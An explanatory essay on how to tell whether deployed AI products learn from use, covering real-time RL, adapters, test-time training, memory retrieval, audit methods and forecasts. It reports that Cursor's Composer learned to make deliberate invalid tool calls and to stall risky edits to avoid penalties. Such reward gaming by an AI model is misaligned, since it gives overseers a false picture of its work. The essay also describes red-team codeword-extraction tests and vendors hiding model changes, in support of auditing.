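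*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. If the new version passes a set of automated tests, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

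Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users over the same period. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are small and the post gives no margins of error, but the comparison controls for the date and measures what users did with the work. Cursor also still makes scheduled releases. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reported in May that Composer 2.5 was out and that it was built on the same open checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

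Tab and Composer therefore learn from deployment in the strict sense, but from all their users together, so a firm that joined yesterday gets the same weights as one that has corrected the model for a year.

### An adapter that trains while it serves

It is unclear whether, by October 2026, any commercial product was training separate weights for each customer from everyday use. Jackson and colleagues wrote only that Cursor was exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. Xu and colleagues describe lasting adaptation from an agent's own experience as uncommon in widely deployed agents.

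*CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"), a research prototype by Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), trains a model behind an ordinary chat interface. The system saves each conversation along with a reward. Once it has enough, one processor trains an adapter on random batches of them while another keeps answering users. The server then loads the new adapter without stopping. A training step took 5 to 10 seconds and a conversation took 30 to 60 seconds, so training could easily keep up.

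The test used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 100 scenarios. In each one, the model had a set of rules, such as keeping a codeword secret and writing in formal English. A second model had up to three messages to make it break one, and could adjust its attack after each reply. Fallah and colleagues ran the scenarios in five groups of 20 and saved a checkpoint after each group. PPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning methods:

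| What the system did with its experience | Attacks resisted in later, unseen groups | Attacks resisted in all 100 scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not reported | 27.2% |
| Kept feedback in the context window | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Trained an adapter with REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| Trained an adapter with PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Trained an adapter by self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% |

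The headline figure of 75.2% includes scenarios that the model had already practised. The unseen groups are the better test, and on those, self-distillation still did more than twice as well as keeping feedback in the context. The gap is far too large to be chance, since each figure is an average of nine runs with similar results.

However, the comparison may understate how well written memory can work. The version without training simply kept its most recent feedback, up to 20,000 tokens, and didn't search it or condense it into rules. That is a lot of text about successful attacks for a small model to read, and the model did slightly worse with it than with no feedback. A program also checked every reply against the rules, which gave the adapter a reliable reward that few offices could supply. Fallah and colleagues call the system a prototype and haven't yet tested it on other kinds of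 task.

### Weights that change for one document

In test-time training, a model updates its weights as it processes text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses this to replace part of the context window. An ordinary language model can look back at every earlier token, which gets slower as the text gets longer. The paper's model can look back at only the last 8,000 or so tokens and has to store anything useful from earlier text in its weights.

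It does this by treating the text as a series of exercises. After every 1,000 tokens or so, it measures how badly it predicted them and takes a training step:

new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient of the prediction error

The gradient shows which way to change each weight to increase the error, so subtracting it from the weights reduces the error. Only certain layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each has a fixed layer beside it to preserve what the model already knew. The original training includes this process, so that the model starts with weights that adapt well in a few steps.

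The 3-billion-parameter version of the model predicted the next token in 128,000-token book texts slightly better than an ordinary model with access to the whole text, and it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was very poor at recalling details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in a text of that length, the ordinary model found it 99% of the time and theirs 6%. A model with the same short window and no weight updates found it 7% of the time. The window covers about 6% of the text (8,000 of 128,000 tokens), so the model could probably find the pass-key only while it was still in the window. The weight changes captured something about the book's style or subject, but apparently not the pass-key.

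The model starts each new text from the same initial weights, so the weight changes are real training but don't last. Unless the operator saves them, they don't count as learning after deployment under either the broad or the strict definition. To a user, this would look much like in-context learning, since a new conversation clears the effects of both.

### A frozen model with a trained search

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, left the language model alone and trained the way it chooses its notes. Each record in the memory store has three parts: the request it came from, what the agent did, and a value, Q, that estimates how much the record helps. The software first finds records of similar requests and then ranks them by:

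(1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

Both measures are on a common scale, and λ = 0.5 worked best. Suppose one past invoice scores 1.0 for similarity and −0.5 for value, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. The totals are 0.25 and 0.70, so the model is given the less similar invoice because it has been more useful.

After each task, the software updates the value of every record it used. With a reward r of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a learning rate α, the rule is:

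new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

If α is 0.2, a record's value rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a success and then falls to 0.48 after a failure. About 12% of the records with the highest learned values came from failed attempts, presumably because a near miss can contain a useful warning.

MemRL averaged a 79.4% success rate on four kinds of held-out task from three benchmarks, with the memory store fixed. The same models averaged 70.9% without memory and 76.5% with ordinary search over past records. Most of the gain therefore came from having records, and at most about 3 points came from the learned values and MemRL's other differences from ordinary search. Success rates on the training tasks are less informative because the agent went through those tasks ten times.

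Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning without weight updates, but it may still be learning in the strict sense, since Xu and colleagues count trained retrieval components as real adaptation. Experience adjusts the Q values, as it does weights, but each Q value belongs to a single record and disappears when that record is deleted.

### What an insider can check

An employee or auditor with access to the vendor's files can start by computing their hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it. They record a hash for the main model, every adapter and every trained retrieval component, then repeat this after the firm has used the product for a while. Matching hashes mean the stored parameters are the same. Different hashes show something changed, but the vendor may only have compressed the model to make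 it cheaper to run.

Hashes of stored files can miss weight changes that test-time training makes only in the server's working memory. They can also miss that the server is running a different file from the one the auditor examined. *Are You Getting What You Pay For? (2025)* recommends trusted hardware for the second problem, meaning a processor that can provide evidence of which code and weights it has loaded.

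Training logs can then connect a change to its causes. They should list the records used in each training run and the checkpoint it produced. If the firm's corrections don't appear in the logs, directly or in some processed form, the model can't have learned from them. Corrections that do appear may still have had little or no effect, as when SEAL's baseline trained on a passage and gained less than a point.

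To measure the effect of the firm's corrections, the vendor can train a copy with the corrections replaced by the same number of other examples, so that both copies get equal amounts of training. Training is partly random, so the vendor should train several copies of each kind. Suppose three copies trained with the corrections code 78%, 80% and 82% of the firm's invoices correctly, and three trained without them code 70%, 71% and 72%. The corrections then raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and the scores within each group vary too little to explain the gap.

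This works well for a customer adapter but poorly for pooled training. If a cycle uses 2 billion tokens and the firm supplied 100,000 of them, its share is 0.005%, and leaving it out will probably make no measurable difference. In that case, it is fair to say that the model learned from its users but that nobody can detect this firm's contribution.

### What an outsider can check

The manager should first read the vendor's documentation for statements about training on customers' data, how often the model changes, and whether customers share the same model. She can also ask for a fixed model version, if the vendor offers one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many technical methods for checking such statements need access to things she can't see, such as the model's internal activations.

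A few methods need only the model's answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The manager could apply their test to one product at two dates:

1. Send about 25 fixed prompts ten times each, and save the first 50 tokens of every answer.
2. Do the same at the later date, with the same settings.
3. For each prompt, count how many tokens match, position by position, between pairs of answers from the same date and between pairs from different dates.
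4. Calculate the distance between the two dates, which is the average similarity within the first date, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.

If the averages are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.25, the distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. The tester then shuffles the answers between the dates many times, recalculating the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance of 0.12 or more, the model's behaviour has probably changed.

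In simulations, the test detected compressed and watermarked models at a median rate of about 77% across several kinds of change. More than half the time, it also detected a model that had trained on 1,000 examples of computer code, even though the test's prompts came from Wikipedia, so a tester doesn't have to guess what a vendor trained on. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Each check cost less than a dollar, and 11 services behaved differently from the weights Meta had published.

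Token probabilities reveal much smaller changes. A model gives every potential next token a probability, and some providers report the logarithms of the highest few. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and compare the average log probabilities at two dates. This could detect a single step of ordinary training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one model every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

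The method has two serious limits for detecting a customer adapter. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported log probabilities. Adapter training was also hard to detect with every method they tried. On one small model, 16 steps of adapter training changed the weights about 1,400 times less than ordinary training did. Those steps were deliberately tiny, so an adapter that noticeably improves a firm's invoices may be easier to detect.

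In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a test that works when a provider doesn't report token probabilities. They use prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so a small change in the weights can noticeably change how often each appears in the answers. They report that this costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

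A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers of AI models, cautions that the test covers only the samples it evaluates. A vendor can also hide a change by sending only some requests to the changed model, though *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports more success in detecting this for models with published weights.

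### Why a detected change isn't a lesson learned

In the second half of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, different software or altered instructions, so nobody outside those companies knows how many of the 37 involved training.

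Even if the manager knew that the weights had changed, she wouldn't know whose experience had changed them. She can narrow this down by running the same prompts from her account and a fresh one, with memory off in both. If both accounts change in the same way, the vendor has updated the product for everyone. If only hers changes, the vendor may have trained an adapter for her firm. It may also be testing a new version on some customers, or the product may still be reading some of her notes.

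### Teaching twenty invented conventions

To show that her firm's experience caused the change, the manager has to control that experience. She can do this by teaching the assistant things it couldn't have learned anywhere else:

1. She writes 40 conventions of the same kind and difficulty, such as "aquarium cleaning has the code QT", and draws 20 of them at random.
2. She teaches those 20 through ordinary corrections and never mentions the other 20.
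3. She waits for the vendor's next training update, if it publishes a schedule.
4. She clears the memory stores, as in the wipe test.
5. She asks about all 40 in random order, each in a new conversation with saving switched off. Someone who doesn't know which ones she taught marks the answers.

Suppose the assistant knows 14 of the taught conventions and 1 of the untaught ones. If teaching had no effect, it would have known the same 15 whichever 20 she had drawn. The chance explanation is therefore that her random draw happened to include at least 14 of those 15. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the probability is:

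p = [C(20, 14) × C(20, 1) + C(20, 15) × C(20, 0)] / C(40, 15)

= 790,704 / 40,225,345,056 ≈ 0.00002

The probability of this result arising by chance is about one in 51,000 (one-sided Fisher exact test), so chance is an implausible explanation. A weaker result would need more careful interpretation. With one untaught convention and six taught ones known, the probability would be about 0.046. With one untaught and five taught, it would be 0.09.

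A new model release can't explain the result either, because there is no reason a better model would get the taught conventions right and not the others. This makes the test more informative than comparing the product at two dates, where a new release could account for the improvement.

The remaining alternative explanation is that she failed to clear a store. If the vendor is willing to help, it can settle this by switching off the firm's adapter and repeating the questions. If the score on the taught conventions falls from 14 to about 1, the adapter held them. Without the vendor's help, she can teach the assistant a few more conventions and wipe the stores immediately, as with the planted code 7731, before the vendor can train on the new conventions. If the assistant still knows them after the wipe, a store has probably survived. If it knows them only after a scheduled training update,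 that suggests they are in the weights, though notes that the product rewrites overnight could cause a similar delay.

The manager can also test from a new account with no connection to the firm. If the system gives the code for aquarium cleaning there, the code is stored in something that customers share, most likely the model's weights. That result would also mean that the vendor passes one customer's information to others, so she should test with invented conventions that are harmless to reveal.

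If the taught conventions do no better than the untaught ones, the weights may still have changed. Training on data pooled from many customers can fail to instil one firm's 20 facts. Some training also changes habits instead of facts, as Cursor's did with Tab, so she can include a few habits among the 40 conventions, such as putting the total above the itemised list. The button that clears the notes may also have deleted the adapter.

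### Changed weights without useful learning, and the reverse

Cursor's retraining shows how a model can learn the wrong behavior from experience in deployment. At first, the training process discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests deliberately when a task was likely to fail, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. In both cases, experience in deployment had changed the weights, and an auditor checking hashes and training logs would have found nothing wrong.

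Training can also fail. In Fallah and colleagues' prototype, using each conversation for up to 25 training updates instead of one raised the final score with REINFORCE++ from 31.2% to 43.9%, but allowing up to 50 made the model collapse. A tester who finds that the weights changed therefore still has to measure whether the model's work improved.

On the broad definition of continual learning, weight changes aren't necessary either. MemRL's frozen models did better on held-out tasks because of what the system had recorded and how it had learned to choose among its records. *Continual Learning Exam* also allows that language model agents can learn continually without weight changes.

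The strict definition of continual learning requires a change in trained parameters, so no experiment could show that such a change is unnecessary. Experiments could still show whether frozen models can do everything people want from learning on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets out the case that they can in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. New employees often need six months to become useful, and if a model could fit those six months into its context window and learn from them, nobody would need to retrain it.

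Patel himself doubts this. He argues that a record that grows with every user can't grow indefinitely, and that compressing experience into weights helps people and models generalise. He also estimates that AI labs spend 30 to 50% of their computing power serving users, which currently teaches the models almost nothing. His argument about resources is stronger than his argument about generalisation, for which the evidence is still mixed. In Continual Learning Bench, systems that kept their full history did as well as any others, but only over sequences that fit in the context window.

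## Reaching a verdict on a product or a public claim

Few buyers need to run every test. A firm choosing invoice software can stop as soon as one result answers its question, so it should begin with tests that take little effort and rule out many possibilities. Before testing, it can read the vendor's documentation and ask what the vendor stores and trains for each account, which takes almost no effort.

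### An order for the tests

Checking answers usually takes the most work. If a run uses 400 invoices and a clerk takes two minutes to check each one, checking takes about 13 hours. Using old invoices that the product has never processed reduces this work, because the firm already knows the right codes and a short program can mark the answers.

| Order | Test | Cost | What it can rule out | Who can run it |
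|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fresh account on the same day | One extra run | A vendor upgrade, or ability the model already had | Anyone who can open an account |
| 2 | Related tasks the product hasn't seen | Two runs, plus writing the tasks | Copying stored answers | Anyone, though the customer knows its own rules best |
| 3 | Old skills | Two shorter runs | Improvement at the expense of other abilities | Anyone, with the fresh account as a baseline |
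| 4 | Wipe | One run and a backup | A changed model, if the gain disappears | Developers fully, others as far as the product lets them delete |
| 5 | Learning curve in several orders | Many runs over weeks | One lucky order of tasks | Evaluators and developers |
| 6 | Weight check | Minutes to weeks | Parameter changes that this customer didn't cause | Developers, and evaluators with access to the files |

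The wipe comes fourth because it can destroy the notes that the first three tests depend on, even though it takes less effort than writing new tasks. A customer can rarely run the fifth test, because their real work arrives only once and in one order. For the sixth, the customer can teach the product invented conventions and wait for the next training update.

A developer should start with the weight check. Comparing hashes takes minutes. If every trained file matches, the company has no basis for saying that using the product has lastingly changed its model.

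### Four products that all reached 84%

Suppose a firm tries four invoice-handling products side by side for eight weeks and corrects them all in the same way. Each gets 60% of its invoices right in the first week and 84% in the eighth, so all four vendors can advertise a 24-point rise. In the eighth week, the firm tests each product on 400 new invoices per run:

| Product | What the vendor does | Reset score | Wiped score | Surviving share of the gain | Transfer |
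|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stores past cases | 60% | 61% | 1/24, or 4% | +3 points |
| B | Writes general rules into notes | 60% | 61% | 1/24, or 4% | +15 points |
| C | Trains an adapter for each customer | 60% | 78% | 18/24, or 75% | +12 points |
| D | Moved everyone to a newer model | 84% | 84% | None to compute | Not tested |

A fresh account with D scores 84% on the day it opens, so the firm's eight weeks of corrections added nothing. This rules D out, and its surviving share would be undefined (0/0). D's model did change, but this firm's work didn't cause the improvement. A fresh account can't show whether D learned from all its customers together.

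A and B have the same reset and wiped scores, so the wipe test can't distinguish them. The share of their gain that survived the wipe is 4%, with a margin of about 28 points, so up to a third of the gain might have survived. The transfer test does distinguish them. A's 3 points are within the margin of about 7, so A may only be looking up finished invoices. B's 15 points are well outside that margin, so B's notes evidently help with invoices they don't describe.

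C kept 18 of its 24 points. Its surviving share could be from 54% to 96%, which doesn't overlap with the range for A and B. The other 6 points apparently depended on notes. Before the firm concludes that training produced the 18 points, it should check for a missed store by planting a code and wiping it, then ask the vendor to switch off the adapter. The results don't show whether C or B transfers better, because the 3-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 9 points.

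C's score on old skills also fell by 4 points. If that was from 90% to 86% on 400 tasks, the margin of error is about 4.5 points and the loss may be noise. If the loss is real and all errors cost the same, C would leave the firm worse off only if the firm did more than six times as many old tasks as invoices (24/4 = 6). But if C has become worse at refusing fraudulent changes to bank details, one mistake could outweigh a year of correct invoices.

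| Product | Improved through experience | More than lookup | Changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Not shown | No evidence of it |
| B | Yes | Yes | No evidence of it |
| C | Yes, perhaps at some cost to old skills | Yes | Probably, if the checks find no missed store |
| D | No | No | Yes, but not through this firm's use |

On the broad definition, A, B and C have all learned. On the strict definition, only C has.

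### When the results disagree

Real products will often fall between these four. A product might score 84% with a reset score of 72%. The upgrade then accounts for 12 points of the rise and experience for the other 12, and the firm should calculate the surviving share from only the 12 points due to experience.

A gain may also remain after the wipe without transferring to new tasks, either because the adapter memorised old invoices or because the wipe missed a corrected template. Restoring the working folder distinguishes between these two causes.

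The opposite conflict occurs when the hashes show that the weights changed, but the gain disappears when the notes are removed. The vendor has trained something, but the training either didn't produce the gain or produced it only in combination with the notes. The vendor can truthfully say that its model updates on customers' data and that customers get better results, and a reader will wrongly conclude that the updates caused the better results.

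If two results still conflict after these checks, the firm should report them separately instead of averaging them into a score for "learning", so that readers can apply either definition. For C, it could write: "The product scored 24 points higher than a fresh account on the same day. About three-quarters of that difference remained after we cleared the notes, and the vendor says it trains an adapter on our corrections."

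### When the difference matters to a buyer

The difference matters most when somebody wants information removed. If a client asks the firm to delete its details, the manager can remove them from A's cases or B's notes, along with any summaries the software made from them. In C, nobody can reliably remove one client's details from the adapter. The vendor has to discard the adapter and train a new one without that client's invoices, which it can do only if it kept the other training examples.

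Updating a model's weights also affects how long a safety test stays valid. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, so learning from deployment could gradually overwrite its refusals. A buyer of C should therefore repeat the old-skills and safety probes after each update. A buyer of A or B can't skip these probes altogether, because a bad note can also change behaviour, but the buyer can usually delete the note.

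B is more portable because its rules are text, and Tablan and colleagues showed, by swapping memory stores, that one model can benefit from another's notes. C's adapter works only with the model it was trained with. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a LessWrong post that collects forecasts and a small survey, quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that, with a better base model every few months, a vendor has to keep redoing the training or stay one model behind. The buyer should ask for the right to export its corrections, because the next adapter could be trained on them in much less than eight weeks.

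Radical Ventures, an investment firm, describes the same difficulty as an attraction because switching to a competitor after months of use would mean starting over. This benefits the vendor, but a buyer should count it as a drawback.

The cost of reading notes is easy to overestimate. If B adds 2,000 tokens of rules to each of 10,000 invoices a month, it reads 20 million extra tokens, which cost $60 at an assumed price of $3 per million. C saves most of this, but somebody has to train, store and retest its adapter.

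For many firms, none of this will decide the purchase. A company that bills the same 30 clients every month, has no unusual deletion duties and signs one-year contracts can choose between A, B and C on price. Even D may be a good buy at 84%, but a competitor who signs up tomorrow will get the same 84%, and the buyer shouldn't pay extra for a memory feature that contributed nothing.

### Company claims in late 2026

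Announcements rarely include a reset run, so the place to start is the component that is supposed to change.

In October 2026 Meta launched two models with a feature called Active Memory. According to Asianet Newsable's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models for complex professional tasks*, it lets them retain relevant information across conversations. This claim is about storing and retrieving information, so it could be true even if the product's work never improves.

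Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (2026) describes a development pattern that "anyone can use". A pattern open to any customer probably doesn't retrain Claude, so the improvement is more likely to be in the instructions and files around the model. "Self-improving" in the title may still be a fair description of the agent as a whole, which could be tested by comparing the agent with a fresh copy on the same tasks.

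The company Noeri advertises AI that "learns on the job", and its *The plural of intelligence* says that "every task, failure and correction becomes a lesson". Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that the system corrects its instructions, changes the order in which it calls tools, and fine-tunes individual models when necessary, and that the customer's staff approve the changes. One product could therefore resemble both B and C, and a single improvement figure wouldn't show how much each kind of change contributed.

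The company hadn't published independent comparisons by then. Choi says that a small specialised system outperformed GPT-5 on one research group's tasks, but beating another model isn't evidence that the system learned during use. Noeri would have to compare it with a copy that lacked the group's feedback to show that.

Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, comes closest to the strict definition. Its customers start with an open model, collect feedback from their own applications and use it to retrain the model automatically, according to Inc. Russia. Customers including Harvey and Rogo use the platform to train models for contract analysis and business valuation. If the description is accurate, by November 2026 companies were already buying separate weights trained on their own use. But Inc. Russia's report doesn't include any measured improvement from the retraining.

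A verdict has to name the component it applies to, as Devotion AI Labs' product illustrates. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a separate "Conditioning Model" that continuously learns how an organisation works and rewrites employees' prompts before they reach an unchanged frontier model. If the Conditioning Model learns by changing its own weights, it is one of the trained components outside the main model whose status is disputed. Clearing the notes but keeping the Conditioning Model could leave the whole gain in place, while deleting both could remove it.

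### What Patel, Amodei and Douglas predicted

Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, its researcher Sholto Douglas, and Patel have made the best-known public statements about when continual learning will arrive, but none of them specified a test for it.

In June 2025, Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports that he gave 2032 as his median date for AI that can learn any office job through practice as quickly and smoothly as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

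Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that he put the 50% point at the end of 2028. He expects AI systems to be speeding up AI research by then, so an advance that seems due in 2032 would come much sooner.

Amodei was more optimistic. In an interview that The Singju Post (2025) dates to 30 July 2025, he said there was some evidence that continual learning was another problem "not as difficult as it seems". In December, Douglas went further and predicted that it would "probably" be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

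By February 2026, Amodei was also questioning whether continual learning was needed. In an interview with Patel that month, he argued that a trained model with a million tokens of context is already very good at learning and adapting within that context. In another interview that month, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he was sceptical that continual learning was necessarily needed, and suggested that leaving it out might be one way to make AI systems safe.

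Patel set out the case for long context more fully in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Training uses examples very inefficiently, but a company only has to train a model once to use it in billions of sessions. On this view, the important thing is how quickly the finished model learns within a session, and that keeps improving. A context window that held six months of work would then be enough.

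Patel begins his case against by distinguishing tasks that a computer can check from tasks that a model can also practise thousands of times in parallel. Coding allows both. Ordering something on Amazon is easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising its checkout. Nobody can replay building a business or winning an election, and the result may take years. Patel concludes that models need to learn such work from scarce real-world experience.

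Patel doubts that training on short, repeatable tasks alone will produce this ability. His evidence is Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark, which is thin support for a general limit. He also objects that anything learned within a session is wasted unless it is incorporated into the weights. He compares this to a brilliant graduate student who is never allowed to take an internship.

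That objection is strong against a context window that disappears, but weaker against product B, which keeps notes on what it learns for the next session. Patel's own 2032 criterion wouldn't exclude B. It describes how well an AI editor works after six months without specifying where the editor stores what it has learned, so a frozen model with excellent notes could meet it.

Several other forecasters expect that. Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that skills and context would solve most of the problem, and that this would be clear within the year. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better use of notes will make "prosaic" continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the approach to aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings, though it stresses that the model itself stays frozen.

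The writer Dean Ball gave an example the same month. Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his older projects, found that one dataset had needed an unusual preparation step, and planned for it in a new project. Ball struggles to see why this isn't learning on the job, and on the broad definition it may well be. But there was no comparison with a copy of Opus 4.6 that lacked access to the old projects, and that copy might have discovered the step by itself.

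Whether Douglas's prediction holds therefore depends on how strictly it is read. On a strict reading, it looked likely to fail in late 2026. Lawfare wrote that frontier models did not yet have continual learning. In December, Tech.eu wrote that the models companies use don't continuously learn from their staff's unwritten knowledge and need repeated guidance, though the article was about a company selling a remedy. Trajectory's customers may be an exception, but they train specialised versions of open models.

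If learning is defined broadly, the answer depends on what counts as "satisfying". In Continual Learning Bench, the best system closed about a quarter of the gap between its reset score and the maximum. That counts as learning, but an employer would probably not be satisfied with an employee who learned so little. The benchmark tested models from the first half of the year, so it doesn't show what the newest ones can do.

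### Forecasting questions and their wording

Prediction markets have to define their terms so that someone can decide who wins. On Manifold, a play-money site, the questions about continual learning use quite different definitions.

The strictest question is Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* LMArena ranks models by people's votes between their answers. The criteria require a publicly available version of a top-10 model to "encode new information through learned parameters, not context injection". The updates must happen automatically during or after users' sessions and must accumulate.

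The question's creator added the last two conditions in January 2026, after noticing that Google already let customers train adapters for its Gemini 2.5 models. Without those conditions, a customer who trained an adapter by hand might have been enough for a YES. A copy of the question from December 2025, with Manifold's original three conditions, showed a probability of 38%. A copy from May 2026 showed 57%, even though a YES had become harder to reach. Traders had presumably become more confident, but the two probabilities are for questions with different conditions.

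The wording still leaves gaps. The background section lists test-time training as a method that counts, but a model like that of Tandon and colleagues, which starts from the same weights for every text, would fail the condition about accumulating. The criteria rule out weekly batches but don't address a cycle of a few hours, such as Cursor's. They also don't require any improvement over a reset run, so a model that absorbed new facts but lost old skills could still count.

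A companion question, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, mistakenly has different deadlines in its title and criteria. The criteria allow anything "before January 1, 2028", so a launch in the summer of 2027 would meet them but miss the title's deadline.

Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* has almost the opposite criterion. It requires a conceptual advance that makes models "better at learning from context at test time", is available in public models and is widely accepted. A frozen model could therefore resolve this question YES, but not the LMArena question. The price was 40% in October 2025, which isn't comparable with the 38% or 57%.

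A third approach defines continual learning by what a model can do, without specifying the mechanism. One item in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* is "a significant advance in continual learning", for which a model should "remember facts or skills learned over a long period of time like a human". When traders discussed a benchmark as evidence, one objected that nobody had said how large the gains would have to be.

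*Perspectives on continual learning* reports a survey in which five of seven experts gave less than a 50% chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years. Answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points. In two comments, respondents objected that the survey's definition seemed to require weight updates. Another respondent answered 40% but would have said 65% if the question had been about working prototypes instead of widespread use. The sample is tiny, but that 25-point difference is a good reason to check exactly what a forecast covers before relying on its number.

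The invoice products show how much depends on it. Take the forecast "By the end of 2027, a business will be able to buy an AI product that learns from its corrections", and suppose that only one of the four products is on sale:

| Only product on sale | Judged by the rise from week one | Broad definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | YES | YES | NO |
| B | YES | YES | NO |
| C | YES | YES | YES |
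| D | YES | NO | NO |

Even C wouldn't necessarily satisfy the LMArena question. It would also have to run on a top-10 model, and its vendor would have to keep training the existing adapter after users' sessions. If the vendor trained a new adapter from scratch each week, that would be learning in the strict sense, but the answer would still be NO.

### A draft resolution criterion

A better question would resolve each of the three claims separately. It could read as follows:

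1. *Evidence.* By 31 December 2027, an evaluator with no financial interest in the vendor publishes a test of an AI product that any business can buy. The evaluator chooses the tasks and keeps them from the vendor.
2. *Controls.* Each stateful run has a reset run on the same date, with the same model version, instructions and tasks. Another control replaces the stored notes with irrelevant text of equal length. The evaluator uses at least ten sequences with the tasks in different orders, and calculates 95% margins from the variation between sequences.
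3. *Improvement through experience* resolves YES if the average gain on unseen tasks after the last correction is at least 10 points, its margin excludes zero, the product also beats the irrelevant-text control by more than the margin, and its score on at least 1,000 tasks testing old skills falls by no more than 5 points.
4. *More than lookup* resolves YES if part 3 does and the product also gains at least 10 points, with a margin that excludes zero, on related tasks whose answers appear nowhere in its records. It must also beat a program that copies the answer from the most similar past task.
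5. *A changed model* resolves YES if part 3 does, at least half of the gain remains after the evaluator clears every memory store, and that remainder disappears when the vendor restores the trained parameters from before the product's first task. Trained retrieval components count, and the evaluator must name the component that changed.
6. *No result.* If nobody publishes a qualifying test, all three claims resolve NO.

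The test uses ten sequences because five were too few in the earlier example, where gains ranged from −2 to 15 points and the margin of error was about 8.5 points. With the same variation, ten sequences would reduce the margin to about 5 points, small enough to detect a 10-point gain.

If the invoice results held up over ten sequences and the products passed the added controls, A would resolve YES, NO, NO, and B would resolve YES, YES, NO. C would resolve YES on all three, provided that restoring the old parameters removed the surviving gain. D would resolve NO on all three, even though its model had changed and its score had risen as much as the others'.

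The thresholds are judgements, and they can change the verdict. C lost 4 points on old skills, so a limit of 3 instead of 5 would turn all of its answers into NO. The author of a question therefore has to fix the limits before anyone has seen results. A product might also learn well without anyone paying for ten sequences and an audit. Given the rule for missing evidence, forecasters should set their probability for this question below their probability that such a product exists.
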